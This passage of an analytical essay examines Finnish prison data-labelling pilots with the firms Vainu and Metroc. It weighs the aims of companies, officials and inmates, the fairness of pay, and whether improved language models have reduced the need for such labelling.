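Vainu paid for finished labels and left the inmates' conditions to the prison service, which wanted something quite different from the work. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein argue that the pilot worked, for as long as it did, because one activity served several aims at once.

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein describe these aims using an idea of value from the anthropologist David Graeber's 2001 book *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*. Economists usually measure the value of something by what people will pay for it. In Graeber's account, people show what they value through their actions and the social aims they pursue, which may or may not include money. An hour of labelling can therefore have several values. Vainu might value it at a certain number of cents per article, while a counsellor might value it because a restless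 person sat still and read.

This approach lets researchers find out what each party wanted before deciding whether one exploited another, but it does not settle whose aims should prevail if the parties disagree.

### What each party was after

Vainu wanted a steady supply of Finnish labels on demand. Its co-founder Tuomas Rasila also told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that he develops projects by making extremes meet, in this case advanced AI and what he called an "unwanted, low-end workforce". He regarded the pilot as proof that practically anyone willing to label text could do so for Vainu, and that the company could check the results automatically. He reasoned that if this worked in a closed prison, it could work anywhere. He and his colleagues talked, half seriously, about a platform that would send tasks to all sorts of places where people have spare time, but this was outside Vainu's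 business interests.

The pilot proved less than Rasila thought. It showed that ordinary readers of Finnish can label text well, which there was little reason to doubt. Vainu had struggled to find people who would do the work for little money. The inmates had to take part in some activity, and counsellors encouraged them to try this one, but people with spare time elsewhere would have no such obligation.

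The prison service wanted new work for inmates. Companies had gradually been giving prisons less work because they could buy cheaper labour in the Global South. Finnish text was one of the few things companies could not easily send there.

Officials also wanted computers in closed prisons. One told the researchers that nobody can participate in society without digital services and the ability to use them. The service was already planning to put terminals in cells, and inmates could also have labelled text on these. Puolakka reports in *Smart Prisons and Artificial Intelligence Systems Expand in Finland* that Hämeenlinna Prison, which holds 100 women, gave inmates personal devices in 2021, and that a men's prison with nearly 70 inmates began to do the same in December 2022. The service then intended to equip all fifteen closed units, at about two prisons a year. Data labour was a small addition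 to this programme, which could go ahead without Vainu.

Some of the officials' hopes were more about pride than computers. The project manager was glad that the women were part of something good, and told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that the women's intelligence was guiding Vainu's system.

The inmates' wishes are much harder to establish. Rasila assumed that they would feel as he did about being useful. Each finished task improved the AI and permanently saved some human effort, and he believed this could empower someone who had fallen outside society. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein are more doubtful, remarking that people in closed prisons may have given up on such desires long ago. They still write that the project appeared to be "win–win" for everyone involved, though for the inmates that judgement depends on what staff and the company said about them.

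### Hopes held on someone else's behalf

The officials expected most of the benefit to come after release. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein compare this expectation with what the media scholar Brooke Erin Duffy calls aspirational labour. Duffy's 2017 book, *(Not) Getting Paid to Do What You Love*, is about women who create online content, mostly without pay, in the hope that it will eventually bring them money, contacts or a career.

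In the prisons, most of the hopes for the work came from officials rather than the inmates who did it. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein allow that inmates may have had similar hopes, but they observed a professional judgement about what prisoners would need later, and they say the whole pilot was based on it. Nobody expected more than a slightly better chance of coping in a society that runs on computers, whereas Duffy's content creators hoped for dream jobs.

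The researchers do not pursue one consequence of this change to Duffy's idea. A content creator who decides that success will never come can quit. But when an official is the one hoping, the official can keep justifying the work by that hope even if the inmate never shared it. The official also may not find out that the hope was mistaken, because the benefit is supposed to appear after the inmate has left.

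Towards the end of the chapter, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein make their most disputable claim, which is that data labour may be unappealing, exploitative or even dehumanising, but these qualities "become sidelined" when the goal is to improve the lives of people at the margins of a digital society. In their account, the work being cheap, fragmented and without prospects also becomes insignificant when people hope it will help inmates readjust to society, rather than lead to a career.

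This is a convincing description of how the officials thought. Someone who hopes that a nervous reader will gain confidence is unlikely to think much about the price per article. But it does not follow that low pay matters less when the aim is good. The counsellor's intentions did not change what an inmate could buy with the €4.62 received for a morning's labelling.

The aim of rehabilitation could excuse poor terms if better terms would have undermined it, but it is hard to see how they would have. The articles would have been just as useful for reading practice if the allowance had been higher. Higher pay might have required more public money or a change in the law, but those obstacles have nothing to do with rehabilitation.

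The researchers could have made a stronger case by comparing labelling with other jobs in closed wards, which paid the same basic allowance and which the counsellors often thought duller. Labelling may well have been better than packing screws, which is a good reason to offer it, but the pay for both may still have been unfair.

OnLabor, a blog about labour law, took a harsher view of the later Metroc project in September 2023, arguing that the use of prisoners at all pointed to low pay and potential exploitation. As with Taylor's similar charge, the shortage of Finnish readers at least partly explains why prisoners were used. Lehtiniemi's reply to Wired was more cautious than the chapter. He wrote that the project's overall effects "remain ambiguous".

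### How the Vainu pilot ended

By the summer of 2020, the pilot seemed likely to grow. Vainu and the prison service both said they were satisfied, and Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein heard of plans to add more wards. Staff in other prisons had trained as supervisors. But Vainu decided to stop the pilot just as the prisons were about to relax their Covid-19 restrictions.

The decision surprised both the prison service and the researchers. Vainu's new managers had no first-hand experience of the project and did not consider it part of the core business. Officials tried to persuade the company to continue, and even cited Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's research proposal as a sign of the collaboration's value, but Vainu did not change its decision.

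The researchers had a stake in the outcome, because the decision that ended the officials' project also stopped them from doing their planned fieldwork on it. They also give the new managers' side only briefly. These are reasons to read their criticism of Vainu with some caution, though it may still be right.

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein conclude that companies working with public bodies eagerly start projects with the support of public resources, but their commitment can be uncertain and nobody holds them to account if they leave. This fits the pilot well, since prison staff had checked the laptops, supervised the inmates and trained colleagues for an expansion that never came. The researchers also write that most companies have little imagination about automation and do what others have done before them, but one start-up's decision is weak evidence for that.

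Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein also say that the new managers failed to understand the value the project had created. This is hard to reconcile with Graeber's idea that people show what they value through their actions. By that measure, the managers valued other things more. Rasila had cared about the experiment, but his interest did not bind his successors. A prison service that wants such work to survive a change of management needs a contract with a long notice period or a minimum payment, because it cannot rely on the next managers to share its aims.

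### A second attempt with Metroc

Less than two years later, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland tried again. In April 2022 it announced an agreement with Metroc in *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*. Metroc gathers and sorts public information about construction and sells it to clients. Chance had a good deal to do with both this project and the earlier one with Vainu. Metroc's founder, Jussi Virnala, told Min that he had been a summer trainee at the Ministry of Justice ten years earlier, so he called a contact at the prison service. Vainu had come to the prison service because the two shared a building.

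The new pilot was to last one year, with 12 workstations across the prisons of Helsinki, Hämeenlinna, Sukeva and Turku. Before starting, inmates studied material from Metroc about the kinds of construction projects in Finland, the businesses involved and the phases of the work. They then read texts and answered questions, such as whether a document included an approved building permit or whether a project had chosen its contractor. The answers matter to Metroc's clients because suppliers want to hear about a construction project while they can still sell to it.

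Satu Rahkila of the Prison and Probation Service of Finland said inmates could learn the task quickly, so even those with short sentences could take part. The service also said earlier experience had shown that such work suited prisons.

After a year, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland reported that everyone was satisfied. Eleven women had taken part at Hämeenlinna. Metroc's developers met the prisons' work supervisors every month, and Virnala said the company continually updated its application and tasks to suit the prisoners. Metroc worked more closely with the prisons than Vainu, which had said it had no interest in what happened inside the prison. The work also led some inmates to complete a basic AI course from the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor.

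The same announcement introduced the Helsinki researchers' new study and quoted Ruckenstein as saying that public and private needs met "in a functional and exceptional way". She already knew the Vainu pilot well, but she gave this favourable verdict when the research on Metroc was just starting.

Inmates were less enthusiastic. HITB's *These Prisoners Are Training AI*, a repost of Wired's 2023 story, describes a woman in her forties who goes by her prison nickname, Marmalade. During three-hour shifts, she read short passages about real estate and answered yes or no. She found the work "a little boring" and was not sure what it was for. Rasila had expected inmates to be motivated by contributing to something useful, but that is difficult if they don't know what they are contributing to. Robin, in the same project, would have preferred physical work.

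Rahkila told Min that most prisoners who had tried the work wanted to continue. This is compatible with what the two inmates said, because people can find a job dull and still prefer it to the other jobs on offer. It would be useful to know how many continued and what else they could have done.

Lehtiniemi thought the project should stay small. He told Min that companies needing a lot of data in Finnish "have to look elsewhere than the prisons", because the purpose was rehabilitation. People in the prison service had told him the same, and that Finland had too few prisoners for a large operation. He and Ruckenstein had been more open to growth in their 2022 chapter, where they suggested that the Vainu pilot could have become a general platform for data labour with suitable partners.

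Caution was reasonable, because a prison that had promised a company thousands of labels a day would be under pressure to fill its workstations, whether or not the work suited the inmates. But a small project is easier for a company to abandon, especially if the company has other labellers. If each of Metroc's 12 workstations was used for two three-hour shifts a day, inmates would have worked a total of 72 hours a day, about as much as nine or ten full-time employees. Metroc admitted to Min that it could not rely completely on prisoners, and its own staff, including Virnala, also labelled texts.

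Metroc has nonetheless lasted longer as a partner than Vainu. Barry (2024) still described the work as ongoing in *Finnish prisoners are training AI*, an October radio report for The World. That was two and a half years after the launch, twice the length of the Vainu pilot. It is unclear whether inmates were still labelling for Metroc in 2025 and 2026.

### Friction

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi have since approached these conflicting aims through the idea of friction, from the anthropologist Anna Tsing's 2005 book *Friction*. Tsing used the word for what happens when people with different purposes and unequal power have to deal with one another. Friction can slow things down, but it also makes movement possible, as a wheel needs to grip the road to move forward. People can likewise achieve something together without agreeing on why they are doing it.

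In a conference talk in June 2022, *Friction in data labour*, Ruckenstein applied the idea of friction to the Finnish case. Ruckenstein argued that the work looks at first like low-paid ghost work, but that friction helps to uncover the contradictory aims behind it and shows how technical development can be combined with humane penal policy in a particular place. The two researchers' 2025 article, "Friction and Promise in Data Labor", "develops friction as a methodological lens" for examining the prison arrangement, as quoted in the research newsletter Petit Fours (*On imagination, (ir)relevance, and friction*, 2025).

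A researcher who uses friction in this way looks for where people's aims conflict. In the 2022 chapter, the aims are mostly compatible until new managers arrive and fail to appreciate the project. If we look for friction instead, we can see conflicts in the Vainu pilot from the beginning. Vainu wanted many labels promptly, while the prison wanted a few hours of suitable activity. The company did not care who did the labelling, but the counsellors cared mainly that prisoners did it. Nobody had to settle these differences while the project was small and both sides benefited.

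This makes the ending less surprising, but it does not refute the earlier account. Ruckenstein ended her talk with almost the same words as the chapter, saying that people and their guiding values are "the most critical component" when humans and machines work together. Friction also does not settle whether the terms were fair. Vainu could leave if it disagreed with the prison service, while an inmate who disagreed with either had no comparable way out. Tsing's attention to unequal power is useful here, perhaps more than the image of the wheel.

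### Does anyone still need the labels?

Vainu had expected to keep needing Finnish labels, and for a while Metroc's experience supported this. In September 2024, nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT, Virnala told Min that Metroc still had to teach language models to understand Finnish and construction terms.

Language models have since improved enough to process Finnish well and can usually detect whether a document contains an approved building permit without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples. Much of the work inmates did for Vainu and Metroc is therefore probably no longer necessary, although there seem to be no public figures on how many labels either company still uses.

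Companies still need people to check the models. If a model answers about 95% of such questions correctly, a company needs a random sample of around 460 reliably labelled documents to measure its accuracy to within two percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. A few people could label them in days. New types of document would require new checks, so Vainu was partly right that the need would continue. But occasional checking would not give inmates regular work, and a company could easily do it with its own staff.

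The need for Finnish labels has probably fallen, but Finland has more prisoners than it did in 2019. The number rose by around 40%, from 2,748 that year to about 3,900 in September 2026, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland considers sending prisoners abroad to ease overcrowding* (2026). About 950 of the 3,900 were foreign nationals, some of whom may not read Finnish well enough to label it. The prisons are so full that the Ministry of Justice has studied whether Finland could rent places abroad, as Sweden has done in Estonia.

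Finland now has enough prisoners for far more data labour than Metroc's 12 workstations allowed. If one in ten worked three hours a day, they would do the work of about 150 full-time employees. The argument about rehabilitation is therefore the stronger reason to stay small.

Overcrowding could make labelling more attractive to the prison service, because labelling needs little space or equipment. But crowding could also leave staff with less time for each inmate. Järveläinen and Rantanen, who studied a women's prison, found that digital services supported re-entry especially when they came with humane contact between people. The woman who had never used a computer tried labelling only after some encouragement, which a counsellor in a crowded prison may not have time to give.
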